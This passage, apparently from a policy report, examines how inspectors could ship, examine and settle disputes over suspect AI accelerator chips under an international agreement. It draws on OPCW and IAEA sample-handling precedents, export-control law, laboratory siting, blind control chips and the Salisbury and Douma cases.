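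A packed accelerator is small enough to travel in an aircraft cabin rather than the hold, with an escort from each side. But the cases that best resist tampering are made of thick metal, which airport scanners can't image well through, so security staff would probably want to open the case. The data logger inside may also have a lithium battery, which airlines restrict. The parties should agree beforehand that if the case is opened at an airport, both escorts will be present, a camera will record the opening, and new seals will be applied afterwards.

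### The trial shipment of 2003

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), whose inspectors verify that states have given up these weapons, has practised shipping evidence across borders. Its *Off-Site Sample-Handling Exercise* (2003) describes how it sent a liquid, as a stand-in for inspection evidence, from Singapore through its own laboratory at Rijswijk in the Netherlands to laboratories in Britain, South Africa and the United States.

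The team leader divided the sample into vials in Singapore, sealed them and packed them on 25 January. The container stayed there for three more days before going to the airport. No carrier was available to the Netherlands, so it flew to Luxembourg instead. Officials there hurried it through customs, and an OPCW employee escorted it by road to Rijswijk. It arrived at 00:30 on 30 January and spent the night in an archive that people could enter only in pairs. In the morning, staff checked the seals and weighed the vials. They repacked three of the five vials, along with test samples that looked the same, into one container for each laboratory.

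| Destination | Route from Rijswijk | Time until handover | Delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Road and ferry | About 30 hours | Bad weather forced an overnight stop at the port |
| South Africa | Road to Luxembourg, then cargo plane | About four days | Two nights at a contractor's premises |
| United States | Road to Luxembourg, then cargo plane | Nearly a week | The same two nights, then three days' wait for a flight |

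The American flight was late because an airport clearance had not reached the carrier in time, and the carrier flew to Los Angeles only twice a week. The escort had to stop in Washington for entry procedures while the container flew to Los Angeles, so they apparently travelled separately.

A chip would be at greater risk while waiting than while travelling. Two of the OPCW's containers spent 37 hours with a contractor that specialised in dangerous goods. The OPCW saw no need to clear couriers for access to the contents, because it relied on fibre-optic seals and kept the documents with its own escort. Those precautions are reasonable against a curious driver, but not against an intelligence service with 37 hours to work. Guarding a chip on a week-long journey as closely as in a laboratory overnight would take 84 shifts.

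The OPCW concluded that stopovers complicate a shipment because each one adds another state's regulations, and that national officials can speed up a shipment because they know the local customs office. It wanted each receiving laboratory to name its preferred point of entry in advance. It also found that its Rijswijk laboratory would need guards around the clock whenever it held real samples. These lessons apply to chips almost unchanged. The OPCW's concern that an airline or an individual pilot may refuse a chemical sample as dangerous goods does not apply, because chips are harmless.

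Everyone involved in the exercise wanted it to succeed, and no state was under suspicion. The exercise therefore tested the paperwork and the transport, but not what happens when the host does not want the evidence to leave the country.

### What happened in Syria

In later practice, the OPCW tries to limit what has to travel. Its *Sampling and Analysis LAB* describes inspectors dividing a sample into eight portions. They give one to the inspected state, use two on site, and keep five in case the team leader recommends analysis abroad. Inspectors can't divide an accelerator this way, so they must either send it abroad whole or leave it in the country.

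The investigation of an alleged chemical attack in the Syrian town of Douma in April 2018 is a closer parallel. Al-Bab (2018), a blog on Middle Eastern politics, quotes the OPCW's account of how its samples were handled. The team sealed them on camera in front of Syrian representatives, and staff at the OPCW's laboratory later unpacked and divided them. In 2003, the division had taken place in Singapore. Whether because of a new rule or because Douma was dangerous, dividing the samples at the laboratory left the team with less delicate work to do on the host's territory. The samples had reached the laboratory by 4 May, according to an OPCW (2018) statement, and the OPCW (2018) interim report dates the first results to 22 May. So evidence can leave a war zone and produce a result within weeks if the host allows it to leave.

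The inspectors also wanted two chlorine cylinders connected with the attack. In November 2020, a team arrived to take them to the OPCW's headquarters, but Syria said they could not leave the country. According to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2021), the organisation had told Syria not to open, move or alter the cylinders without its written consent. In July 2021, Syria reported that an attack on a military site a month earlier had destroyed them. The site was about 60 kilometres from where inspectors had last seen the cylinders, and Syria had not told the OPCW about the move.

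The OPCW asked how the cylinders had got there and what was left of them. It sent two reminders about the attack and was still waiting for a reply in September (OPCW, 2021). In a Security Council debate summarised by the United Nations, Britain's representative called the move unacceptable, while Russia's representative found it odd that the OPCW paid more attention to the cylinders than to the air strike.

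An operator could do the same with a suspect chip, and a fire in a server room would be easier to explain than an air strike. An agreement that lets inspectors remove a chip should therefore let them take it away on the same visit. If the host blocks its departure, the chip should stay under both sides' locks, and the host should bear the consequences if it is lost. Otherwise, a host that expects a bad result has a reason to delay.

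### Immunity for samples

Chemical weapons inspectors can rely on a treaty when they carry samples and equipment across borders. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, their samples and approved equipment are inviolable, subject to the Convention's other provisions, and exempt from customs duties. The same protection applies when inspectors cross the territory of another member state. The inspected state can check the equipment at the point of entry and exclude anything that does not match the approved description or lacks the right documents.

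This protection would have gaps for a chip. It covers samples "carried by" the inspectors, so a container that flies separately from its escort may be less protected. A state that has not joined the Convention has no obligation under it to protect the samples. The clause also exempts samples from duties but does not mention export bans. That omission mattered little for a few vials of liquid, but an export ban could stop an accelerator at the airport.

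The IAEA has broader protection. The *Agreement on the Privileges and Immunities of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1959) makes the agency's property immune from search, confiscation and any other interference, wherever it is and whoever holds it. This immunity also covers things in the agency's custody that it does not own. Goods the agency imports or exports for its official use are exempt from customs duties and from "prohibitions and restrictions on imports and exports". An inspectorate for AI chips would need this last exemption most. The agreement binds only the states that have accepted it.

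The IAEA warns in its guidance to states that customs offices can delay inspections by charging the agency duty from which it is legally exempt. It recommends that customs officials who are unsure call the national nuclear authority, and cites one state whose airport customs office keeps a copy of the relevant protocol and an updated list of inspectors. A chip inspectorate would need similar arrangements, with an officer in each country on call at all hours.

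None of this protection extends to AI chips. The Convention forbids its inspectors to go beyond their mandate, which concerns chemical weapons, and the IAEA's immunity serves the functions in its statute, which are nuclear. Neither the Convention's inspectors nor the IAEA's could therefore protect an AI chip by travelling with it. An agreement on AI would have to create its own immunity, and the IAEA's text is the better model because it deals with export restrictions directly.

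### Export controls on a suspect chip

Without such an immunity, a chip on its way to a laboratory is an ordinary export. American law matters most because American companies design many of the leading accelerators and it also covers many chips made abroad with American technology. The US Export Administration Regulations classify accelerators mainly by total processing performance. This is the chip's operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, using the operation length that gives the highest result. An Nvidia H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its score is about 15,800, compared with the main threshold of 4,800.

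Sending an H100 from the United States to China requires a licence. In January 2026, the Commerce Department began to consider applications for chips up to roughly the level of Nvidia's H200 case by case, instead of presuming refusal. It attached conditions designed for sales, such as an assurance that American customers would still get enough chips. These conditions make little sense for a single used chip that a laboratory will destroy. The rules have also changed so often since 2022 that an agreement should not depend on them. It would be safer for each state to promise in advance to grant licences for inspected chips.

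A chip sent from China to an American laboratory needs no American export licence, but China can block its export. China's Export Control Law of 2020 allows temporary controls of up to two years on goods that are not on its control list. Its Data Security Law of 2021 bars organisations from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law-enforcement bodies without approval. China could argue that the keys and firmware in a chip are data and that the inspectors are a law-enforcement body.

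If inspectors take an American chip from China to a third country, American law treats the trip as a re-export, and whether it needs a licence depends on where the chip is going and who will receive it. A stop on the way does not change the destination under American law, so a chip flown from the United States to China through Luxembourg is still an export to China, although Luxembourg can apply its own rules while the chip is there.

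Smuggled chips are harder to move because American rules forbid people to transport, store or service an item that they know was exported illegally. An inspector who finds a smuggled H100 in a Chinese data centre might therefore need American permission to take it away. The Commerce Department addressed a similar problem in guidance of May 2025. It warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips could break American rules, but said that it would not pursue people who obtained one solely for technical analysis, such as destructive testing, to find out what the chip could do. Inspectors searching for tampering have a different purpose, so they should ask the department before relying on this guidance.

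The existing licence exceptions fit these shipments badly. One lets companies service equipment they lawfully exported, or send one-for-one replacement parts, without a separate licence. It would not obviously cover the suspect chip, because the laboratory neither repairs nor returns it. It might cover the operator's replacement chip, since it requires the old part to be destroyed or returned. Another exception covers some shipments for the IAEA and the OPCW, but it names those organisations, so a new inspectorate would have to be added.

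A dead chip probably remains subject to export controls. Its performance score under the rules depends on its theoretical maximum, not on a test, so an H100 killed by static still scores 15,800. The status of a partly dissolved chip is less clear. A regulator would probably treat a bare die as the same product if it could still compute in a new package, but might not if the die had lost its wiring layers, because it could never compute again. Detailed images of the layers could reveal the design and may count as controlled technology, so a laboratory could need a licence to email them abroad even if the chip never moved. Exporters can ask the Commerce Department for a written classification of an item, and the parties should request one for each stage of the examination before shipping the first chip.

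### Three places for the laboratory

Nuclear inspectors have made uranium hexafluoride, a reactive gas, cheaper and safer to transport by capturing it in solid pellets, according to Nuclear Engineering International. An accelerator can't be converted into an easier form to ship, because the laboratory needs the board and the memory as well as the die. The alternative is to bring the laboratory closer to the chip. The table compares possible locations, and its judgements are inferences.

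| Location | Equipment | Confidentiality | Exposure to pressure from the host |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the data centre | Poor beyond the tests that leave the chip whole | Best | Highest |
| Elsewhere in the host state, under joint control | Good, if the verifier can trust it | Good | High |
| In a neutral state | Good, and shared by many states | Weakest | Lowest from the host, but others may interfere |

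The Chemical Weapons Convention calls for samples to be analyzed on site where possible, and *Procedures for sample collection, handling, storage, transport, and analysis*, from the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), also allows on-site analysis in investigations of alleged chemical and biological attacks. The most elaborate on-site laboratories are at the large plants that extract plutonium from spent nuclear fuel. The IAEA and the Japanese authorities share one at Rokkasho in Japan, and European inspectors have had their own at Sellafield in Britain and La Hague in France.

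Those plants were built to produce a steady stream of samples for decades, and plutonium is difficult to transport. Inspectors might take a handful of chips a year from a data centre. A data centre is also a bad place for an electron microscope, because its fans and heavy electrical currents create vibration and stray magnetic fields that disturb the instrument. Few operators would want tanks of acid next to their servers. Inspectors could still bring an infrared camera, a small X-ray machine and equipment for electrical tests. If these resolved the suspicion, the chip would not have to leave the site.

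A single laboratory in the host state could serve every data centre in the country. The chip would travel by road under both sides' locks and would not need an export licence. But the verifier would have to bring in its instruments, which can also require a licence. In September 2024, the United States put export controls on certain scanning electron microscopes designed to image chips, so an American verifier might need a licence to send its microscope to China.

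The host could buy the microscope, but the verifier would then have to trust the host's equipment. When the IAEA shares equipment with operators, its guidance requires it to authenticate the data before using them. Authentication is much easier for a radiation sensor than for a microscope whose software assembles thousands of images. However, a laboratory in the host state would better protect confidentiality. The IAEA sometimes leaves original photographs at the inspected site under its own seal, and a chip laboratory could keep the layer images in the country the same way. The verifier could re-examine them in a dispute, and the vendor's design would not cross a border.

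The greater danger is that the host can decide who enters the country. In 2021, the OPCW wanted to replace its one employee in Damascus, where staff normally served for six weeks. Syria did not answer its visa requests for eleven weeks. Syria also ignored a request to admit a team that was due to question officials about its chemical weapons, and the OPCW had to postpone the visit. A host could wait until a chip was half delayered and then refuse a visa to the next engineer. Either the laboratory would have to stop work, or the host's technicians would carry on alone.

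Two rival powers could reduce this risk by each hosting a laboratory for the other's inspectors, because a state that kept out the other's engineers could expect its own to be kept out too. This would not help a small state with no data centres that anyone wants to inspect.

Sending the chip to a laboratory in a neutral state puts it beyond the host's reach, but others could still try to reach it. In April 2018, Dutch authorities caught four Russian intelligence officers near the OPCW's headquarters in The Hague with equipment for breaking into its wireless network. The officers had planned to travel to Switzerland, where a laboratory at Spiez analyses samples for the OPCW. A laboratory that held rival powers' chips and layer images would be at least as attractive a target. The neutral state would also need to buy chips from one of those powers and trade with the other, so either could put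 pressure on its government.

The remains of examined chips cause another problem. The IAEA examines nuclear samples at Seibersdorf in Austria, a neutral country. World Nuclear News' *Cooperative effort secures plutonium removal* (2022) reports that about 15 years of samples had left plutonium there, which the United States took away after several years of joint preparation with the IAEA. China would be very unlikely to let the United States take away pieces of Chinese chips. UNODA's procedures continue the custody record until the samples are destroyed, which for a chip should include every fragment of the die and the memory that holds its keys.

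For most suspicions, it would make sense to start with tests at the data centre and use a host-state laboratory if those are not enough. When inspectors suspect the host government itself of having altered the chips, it is worth sending them to the neutral laboratory, because the host then has the most to gain from interfering. The parties need to agree on this rule before anyone removes a chip. After that, an operator who knows what the laboratory will find can be expected to favour the host-state laboratory, where its own government issues the visas.

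## Split samples and independent laboratories

Any laboratory can make a mistake or lie, so chemical and nuclear inspectors divide a sample, send portions to laboratories that work independently, and keep some in reserve. This works because portions of a well-mixed liquid are very similar. The two halves of a chip contain different circuits, so inspectors have to get a second opinion in other ways, all of which let them check less than a split sample would.

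### From a chemical sample to a report

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the inspected state's staff normally take the sample at the inspectors' request and in their presence. The state may keep a portion of every sample or take a duplicate, so it can run its own analysis if it doubts the result. The OPCW usually divides a sample into eight portions and reserves five for possible analysis abroad. Before the inspectors leave, they give the state a list of the samples they are removing. The state's representative countersigns the list to confirm having seen it, which does not imply agreement with the findings.

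Samples that go abroad must go to at least two laboratories that the OPCW has designated for the work. Its Director-General chooses the laboratories, and its staff account for every portion and take back whatever is left over. *Advice on chemical weapons sample stability and storage* (Timperley, Forman and colleagues, 2018) explains that the two laboratories are in different countries and work without seeing each other's results. The OPCW accepts that a chemical was present only if both find it. The final report describes the laboratories' equipment and methods, and the state can attach its comments. The OPCW does not publish which laboratories took part, according to its page *Designated Laboratories*, which probably makes it harder to put pressure on them.

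Requiring both laboratories to agree makes false accusations rare, but more violations go undetected. If each laboratory finds 90% of real traces and wrongly reports a chemical in 1% of clean samples, and their mistakes are unrelated, requiring agreement will detect 81% of the traces and wrongly flag only 0.01% of the clean samples. The OPCW has reason to accept more missed violations. It considers false positives one of the biggest challenges in its sampling because of their political consequences.

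The same rule would help a chip inspectorate. If each laboratory wrongly flags one sound chip in a hundred, requiring a second laboratory to confirm each finding on the same chip would cut the chance of at least one false alarm in a sample of 230 from about 90% to about 2%. But the second laboratory needs something left to examine, and its errors must be unrelated to those of the first, and both conditions are hard to meet with chips.

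Inspectors can also send samples whose contents they already know. A blank should contain nothing of interest, so a chemical found in it points to contamination. A control contains a chemical added on purpose, so a laboratory that misses it has a weak method or a careless analyst. The test samples that the OPCW packed beside its real vials in the 2003 exercise looked the same from outside. This matters because a laboratory may take more care over a sample it recognises as a test.

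### How laboratories qualify

The OPCW designates a laboratory only if it has an accredited quality system and has done well in its last three proficiency tests. In each test, the organisers add chemicals to samples and the laboratories have to identify them. According to Timperley and colleagues, a laboratory gets an A if it finds all the chemicals and makes no reporting errors, and a B if it misses one chemical or makes one reporting error. Three As, or two As and a B, are enough to meet the testing requirement. A laboratory that reports a chemical that isn't there fails the test and loses its designation.

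The OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026) lists 29 laboratories in 24 states, including the United States, China, Russia and Iran. Four were under temporary suspension in March 2026 and could not receive real samples. Even good laboratories make mistakes. In a 2024 test, laboratories in Belgium and Algeria missed the same chemical (OPCW, 2025). In an earlier test, three of 22 laboratories reported chemicals that were not in the samples (OPCW, 2010). All of these laboratories knew they were taking a test, so their error rates in ordinary work could be higher.

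These tests take a lot of preparation. Britain's defence laboratory spent months checking the samples it made for the 2024 test, and the participants then had 15 days from opening them to reporting, according to Wired-Gov's *A quarter century of chemical weapons prevention*. A new kind of test takes far longer to develop. The OPCW (2026) ran seven exercises and a trial test on biological toxins between 2016 and 2024, then finished a second trial in March 2026, which it described as a step towards an official test. Toxin analysts at least had established methods to start from. An agreement on AI chips should probably not count on having designated laboratories in its first few years.

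For its eleventh biomedical test, the OPCW (2025) arranged for the British defence laboratory to help prepare the samples and for a Chinese military medical laboratory to help evaluate the results. This arrangement would suit chips very well, because if rival powers divide the work this way, neither can both prepare the samples and evaluate the results.

### Swipes and coded labels

The IAEA looks for undeclared nuclear work by wiping surfaces with cotton cloths ten centimetres square, which pick up millions of dust particles. Wagman, in *Detecting Nuclear Material Smaller Than a Pin*, describes inspectors working in pairs, with one handling the dirty cloths and the other handling the equipment. They swipe their own clothing first so analysts can recognise particles the inspectors brought with them. A kit holds six to ten cloths, and inspectors wipe surfaces several times, according to the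 IAEA's *Swipe Check*.

At the IAEA's laboratories in Austria, staff replace each sample's label with a code that hides the country and place of collection. After a screening for radioactivity, analysts assign the sample to at least two laboratories for closer analysis. The IAEA mixes in control samples without telling the laboratories which they are. It also archives samples in Austria.

The IAEA's network had 26 laboratories in 2025, in 13 countries and the European Commission. *Accomplishing the Mission* (Kuno, Vogt and colleagues, 2018) notes that member states run and pay for the outside laboratories. These laboratories are therefore independent of one another, but not of governments. The IAEA protects against government influence by sending each sample to more than one laboratory and not telling any of them whose it is.

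Chips are more like swipes than like the liquids that the OPCW divides. One method of analysis dissolves the entire cloth, so a second laboratory needs another cloth wiped on the same surface. Each cloth picks up different particles, and one may carry a speck of highly enriched uranium that another missed. A clean second swipe therefore doesn't refute a positive first one, and the same problem arises when inspectors send a second chip to replace one that a laboratory has destroyed.

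### Why half a die is a poor sample

Splitting a sample assumes that each portion represents the whole. Jawerth (2016), in *Revealing facts through science for nuclear verification*, describes a case where this assumption holds. The operator of a nuclear plant takes a few grams from a barrel of uranium oxide while an inspector watches, and because the powder is uniform, the IAEA can calculate how much uranium the whole barrel contains. When a material is too uneven for a representative sample, the IAEA uses other methods.

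Liquids divide well because even a tiny amount of a dissolved substance contains so many molecules. A billionth of a gram of the nerve agent sarin contains about four trillion. If an inspector stirs it into a liquid and pours out eight equal portions, each gets roughly 500 billion. But if someone has added a hundred logic gates to the security module in one corner of a die, and the inspectors cut the die in half, one laboratory gets all the added gates and the other gets none. The two laboratories can then disagree even if both report correctly. The saw also destroys a strip of circuits, which neither laboratory can examine.

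Accelerators contain many repeated circuits, which helps a little. An H100 has more than a hundred copies of the same computing core, so each half would contain dozens. A laboratory could compare the copies with one another without a reference layout, and a change to one of them should stand out. But a die may have only one security module, and someone who wanted to forge certificates would probably alter that module.

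Firmware and images are data, so every laboratory can have an exact copy. However, any error in the original reading will be in every copy. If the chip returned false data when its firmware was read, both laboratories will have the same false data.

### Substitutes for a split sample

Inspectors could give each laboratory a matched chip (one of the same model and production lot). They could also divide a single die by region or by layer, have several teams analyse the same raw images, or lock a matched chip away as a reserve. Nobody seems to have published a procedure for any of these with suspect accelerators, so the judgements in the table are inferences.

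| Substitute | Errors it can catch | Errors it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| A matched chip for each laboratory | A laboratory's mistake or lie about a change that all the chips share | Any mistake or lie about a change to one chip |
| Different regions of one die | Mistakes where the regions overlap | Everything outside the overlap |
| Different layers of one die | Connections that do not line up from one layer to the next | Most mistakes within a layer |
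| Shared raw images, analysed separately | Misreadings, software faults and false claims about what the images show | Faked images, damage during preparation, images of the wrong chip |
| A sealed reserve chip | The same as a matched chip, but years later and perhaps with better methods | The same as a matched chip |

Matched chips are most useful if they come from more than one place, such as the operator's server room and the maker's warehouse. If only the operator's chips have a change, someone probably altered or swapped them after they left the factory. The two sides should pick each group by a joint draw.

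Dividing a die by region saves time but provides little checking. If two laboratories take turns with the same die and each images 60% of it, both will have imaged only the 20% in the middle. Dividing it by layer works somewhat better. One laboratory could examine the transistors from the back and leave the wiring for the other, and the vertical connections in the two sets of images would have to line up. They would also line up if the images came from two chips of the same model, so the laboratories would still need the marks along the die's edge to show that they had examined the same die.

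Sharing images is inexpensive and lets teams with different software and loyalties look for the same change. Both teams can still miss it for the same reason, since a speck of dust that hides a row of cells in an image hides it from everyone. The second team should therefore get each layer's images before the first laboratory removes that layer, so the team can ask for another picture if an important area is blurred or dirty. Pausing for a day at each layer of a 100-layer chip would add more than three months, so the parties might pause only at the transistors and the lowest wiring.

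The closest equivalent to a split sample may be a rule that a laboratory must stop as soon as it finds a suspicious spot and seal the die with that layer still in place. Another laboratory then images the same spot with its own microscope. This would expose faked pictures, dust and most clerical errors. It wouldn't expose a laboratory that had made the change itself with an ion beam, and it can't help when a laboratory misses a change and strips the layer away.

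Reserve chips should keep longer than reserve chemicals. Timperley and colleagues say that a stored chemical can break down within weeks or months in the worst cases, and they recommend that laboratories analyse wipes within a month. The circuits of a chip in a dry, sealed bag should last for decades, so laboratories could examine a reserve chip later with better microscopes. Its firmware may not last as long, because the electric charge that stores it in flash memory slowly leaks away. Whoever holds the reserve chip could also swap it for another, so each side should put its own lock on it.

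All of these arrangements add items to track. The OPCW's *Investigative Science and Technology* (2019) relays European Union recommendations that every part taken from an exhibit should have its own code and a clear link to that exhibit. One accelerator can yield a board, a lid, several dies and memory stacks, and thousands of images. If three matched chips are in the building and a technician labels a file only "layer 12", the file is nearly worthless because the label doesn't identify the chip.

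### A lot-wide change and a single altered chip

Suppose somebody changed the masks at the factory, so that every chip in a lot has the same extra circuit. The inspectors send one chip to an American laboratory and one to a Chinese laboratory, and lock a third away. Each laboratory has a 90% chance of finding the circuit, so there is an 81% chance that both do. If only one finds it, a third laboratory can open the reserve. The chance that at least two of the three find it is

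3 × 0.9² × 0.1 + 0.9³ = 97.2%

Two laboratories are also very unlikely to report the same nonexistent circuit in the same place by accident. If a change was made to every chip in a lot, giving each laboratory a matched chip from that lot therefore works almost as well as dividing a liquid sample between them.

Agreement between the two laboratories could still mislead. Chip makers revise their designs, and if the maker supplied the layout for an older revision, both laboratories would report a change that the maker had made openly. Both would also miss any change that their shared method cannot detect, such as a swap between look-alike cells. If a change is real and affects the whole lot, the factory or the designer is more likely to be responsible than the operator, who may have bought the chips in good faith.

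Suppose somebody altered only the suspect chip. The American laboratory destroys it and reports an extra circuit. The Chinese laboratory examines a matched chip and finds nothing, and so does the laboratory that opens the reserve. These two clean results don't show whether the destroyed chip was altered, because the other chips would be clean whether it alone was altered or the American laboratory was wrong. The operator will still present them as a refutation of the American finding.

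Bayes' rule makes this concrete. Suppose that after the American report, a neutral observer considers three explanations: a 40% chance that the whole lot is altered, a 30% chance that only the suspect chip was, and a 30% chance that the laboratory was wrong. The other laboratories find a change 90% of the time and, for simplicity, never raise false alarms. Two clean results have a probability of 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, if the whole lot is altered, and 100% under either of the other explanations. The relative weights become 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.004 for the lot, 0.3 for the single chip and 0.3 for the error, which gives

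| Explanation | Before the clean results | After them |
|---|---|---|
| The whole lot is altered | 40% | 0.7% |
| Only the suspect chip was altered | 30% | 49.7% |
| The laboratory was wrong | 30% | 49.7% |

The observer can now nearly rule out a change to the whole lot, but is no closer to knowing whether the American laboratory was right, and finding a hundred more clean chips wouldn't help determine that.

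Between these extremes, somebody may have altered some of the chips in the lot. If 10% are altered, there is a 19% chance that at least one of the two extra chips is altered, and a second chip with the same change would strongly support the American report. If 1% are altered, the chance is only 2%. Further chips only enlarge the random sample, so a 90% chance of drawing an altered one still requires 22 chips if 10% are altered, or 230 if 1% are.

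A single altered chip is harder to deal with, and may well be the more common case when suspicion prompts the inspection. If inspectors take a chip because it behaved oddly, its neighbours are weak evidence about it. Only the chip's remaining layers, its images, the machine logs and the tests run before anyone opened it can support or undermine the finding. The parties should make preserving these a higher priority than paying for a large reserve.

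### Measuring a laboratory with control chips

The 90% figure in these examples is an assumption. Inspectors could measure it instead by sending the laboratory some control chips that they know to be altered and others that they know to be unaltered, without saying which chips are controls. The results would show how often the laboratory misses an alteration and how often it reports one that isn't there.

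A few controls don't reveal much. A laboratory that misses a share m of altered chips will find the change in n of them in a row with probability (1 − m)ⁿ. If that probability is below 5%, a perfect score is good evidence that the true share is smaller than m. Setting it equal to 5% gives

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a laboratory catches all five altered chips in a test, its true miss rate could still be as high as 45%. If it catches all 30, the rate could still be nearly 10%, and lowering that limit to 1% requires catching all 299. At $30,000 each, 30 chips cost $900,000 and 299 cost about $9 million, not including months of microscope time. The same formula applies to false alarms on unaltered chips. A chemist, by contrast, can test a laboratory with a few cheap vials. In one of the IAEA's (2026) radioactivity tests, which is separate from its inspections, each participant receives eight items: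 five to be scored, two for checking their measurements, and a blank.

Altered controls are also hard to get. A factory could make them with new masks, but a mask set for an advanced chip costs millions of dollars. A technician could alter finished chips with an ion beam, but the cuts leave traces that a factory change would not, so the laboratory might learn to detect those traces instead of the alteration.

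The maker has good reasons to refuse. If an altered accelerator went missing from the programme, it could end up in a customer's server and damage the maker's reputation. To design a convincing alteration, the maker would also have to work out where the chip is most vulnerable, and it would be giving that information to a laboratory that may answer to a foreign government.

An operator has even more to lose, because a hostile verifier could use a stock of altered chips of the same model as the operator's to plant evidence. The operator could also abuse the stock by claiming that a chip found in its server room was a mislaid control. Control chips would therefore need a chain of custody at least as strict as the suspect chip's, with both sides holding a signed list of the control chips' identities.

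Inspectors could avoid most of this by altering the reference layout and leaving the chips alone, as Puschner and colleagues did in their benchmark. The inspectors could plant such changes in the layout for every examination, including the real ones. Airports test their staff in a similar way, by having software insert pictures of weapons into X-ray images of passengers' bags. Applied to chips, which is an inference and not an existing practice, it might work like this:

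1. The inspectorate plants 40 changes in its copy of the layout, including some look-alike cells.
2. It gives both sides a hash of the original layout and of the list of changes, so that nobody can alter either later.
3. The laboratory compares the chip with the doctored layout and reports every mismatch.
4. The inspectorate reveals the list. The share of planted changes that the laboratory found measures its performance on that very chip, and any mismatch that isn't on the list needs an explanation.

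If the laboratory finds 36 of the 40 planted changes, the parties know that it missed about a tenth of changes of that kind, and they haven't had to make any altered chips. The method would not test whether the laboratory can detect altered firmware, substituted dies, or doping changes that the layout does not record. A laboratory that kept the layout from an earlier examination could also find the planted changes by comparing the two files without looking at the chip. It should therefore do the comparison on the inspectorate's computers and leave the file there.

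### Hiding a chip's origin

Blind testing works only if the laboratory can't tell a control from a suspect chip. A new label hides most of what could identify a swipe, but a chip also has a serial number on its package, a firmware version number and possibly another serial number in its fuses. The model alone can reveal the country. For example, Nvidia designed its H20 for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules. Dust, worn contacts and fatigued solder show that a chip has spent years in a server, so a new control would be easy to recognise.

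Inspectors could grind off the serial number and replace the firmware to hide a chip's identity, but that would destroy evidence the laboratory needs. The scratches and saw marks that connect a die to its server slot are also clues to its origin, so a laboratory can't verify a chip's identity without learning it.

Different people could check the chip's identity and examine its circuitry. An intake team, with both sides watching, would check the seals, match the photographs, open the package and read the fuses. A second team would prepare and image the die. Analysts in another building or country would receive only coded image tiles, without the areas that show the fuses or the die's edge. They could still recognise the chip model, but not the operator or the individual chip. This blinds the analysts who decide whether a cell is wrong, but not the technicians who handle the die and could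 damage or change it.

A sample is also harder to identify when it is one of many. The IAEA collected more than 470 environmental samples in 2021, so an analyst with one coded cloth has little idea where it came from. If a chip inspectorate sends out only five accelerators a year, and newspapers have just reported a dispute over one of them, laboratory staff can guess which one it is. The inspectors could send nine used control chips with each suspect chip, at a cost of $270,000. If a technician who could not tell the ten chips apart invented a finding about one, there would be a nine in ten chance that the inspectors already knew that chip's condition.

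## Settling a disputed finding after the chip is gone

Suppose a laboratory reports an extra circuit in the security module of an operator's accelerator. The operator replies that the report is false, or that the verifier planted the circuit. By then the laboratory may have stripped away the layer where it reported the circuit, leaving the two sides to argue from images, fragments and their records.

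### What the operator can reply

The operator could plausibly reply in at least five ways, and each reply requires a different part of the record. No agreement sets this out for chips, so the table is an inference.

| The operator's reply | Records that bear on it | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| It was the wrong chip | The signed list of chips, and overlapping photographs from the server slot to the die | A swap before the draw |
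| Somebody altered it on the way | Seals, both sides' handover records, photographs from each end | Tampering by someone who can defeat the seals |
| The laboratory damaged it | Images from before and after each step, machine settings | Damage to a layer before anyone had imaged it |
| Chips of this model vary | The maker's list of revisions, matched chips | Revisions that the maker forgot or hid |
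| The images are fake | Hashes, machine logs, whatever is left of the die | Images that were false from the start, if nothing is left of the die |

The type of alteration can rule out some of these replies. An operator can contest a missing part more easily than an extra one, because polishing too far can erase a wire but cannot add a row of working gates. An ion beam can cut wires on a finished chip and lay down new ones, but it cannot practically build new transistors, so an extra circuit that contains transistors almost certainly dates from the factory. Somebody could still have swapped the whole chip for one from an altered lot, but the identity photographs should reveal the swap.

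It is harder to tell when a wire was rerouted. Anyone who moved it after manufacture had to dig down to it from the front of the die or through the silicon at the back, leaving a trench that would remain visible until the laboratory ground that surface away. The laboratory should therefore image both faces of every die closely before thinning either, even though nobody yet knows whether there will be a dispute.

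Ordinary variation can also look suspicious. Nvidia enables 132 of the 144 computing cores on the most common version of the H100, and the disabled ones can differ from chip to chip. Designers also scatter unused gates across a die so they can later repair a fault by changing only the wiring. An analyst who did not know this might mistake a repair for a hardware trojan. The maker should hand over its revision history before the examination, because a history first produced after an accusation would look like an excuse.

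### The dispute over the Salisbury samples

On 4 March 2018, a nerve agent poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter Yulia in Salisbury, England. A police officer also fell ill. Britain accused Russia, which denied any involvement, and asked the OPCW to identify the chemical independently.

OPCW's *Update by the Director-General to the Executive Council at Its Fifty-Seventh Meeting* (2018) reports that its team collected its own samples, sealed them and brought them to the OPCW's laboratory on 23 March. Staff split them in front of a British expert and gave Britain one portion of each. They sent the environmental samples to two designated laboratories and the biomedical samples to two others. According to OPCW's *Summary of the Report on Activities Carried Out* (2018), the team had checked the three patients against official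 photo identification before taking their blood. It also obtained portions of the samples British authorities had collected, to check Britain's analysis. The laboratories confirmed the chemical that Britain had identified, and the team noted its high purity. The summary, dated 12 April, contains nothing about where the chemical came from.

Two days later, Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said that one of the laboratories, at Spiez in Switzerland, had also found BZ, a drug once developed as a weapon to incapacitate soldiers, and its precursor in the samples. He said Moscow had received this information confidentially (PBS's *Watchdog agency chief rejects Russian claim of 2nd nerve agent*). He argued that the victims' symptoms fitted BZ better and asked why the OPCW had left the Swiss conclusions out of its report (TASS's *Russia asks OPCW why Swiss experts’ conclusions on Salisbury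 case omitted*). Lavrov also said that NATO countries had stocked BZ and that the Soviet Union had not, but according to Arms Control Law's *Novichok between opinion and fact* (2018), the Soviet Union or Russia had a variant of it.

The Spiez laboratory could not defend itself because its contract with the OPCW barred it from confirming or denying anything, its spokesman told Russian media. On 18 April, the OPCW's Director-General, Ahmet Üzümcü, told member states that a precursor of BZ known as 3Q had been in a control sample prepared by the OPCW's own laboratory (OPCW, *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council*, 2018). He said that two designated laboratories had duly reported it, and that no laboratory had identified any further chemical in the Salisbury samples.

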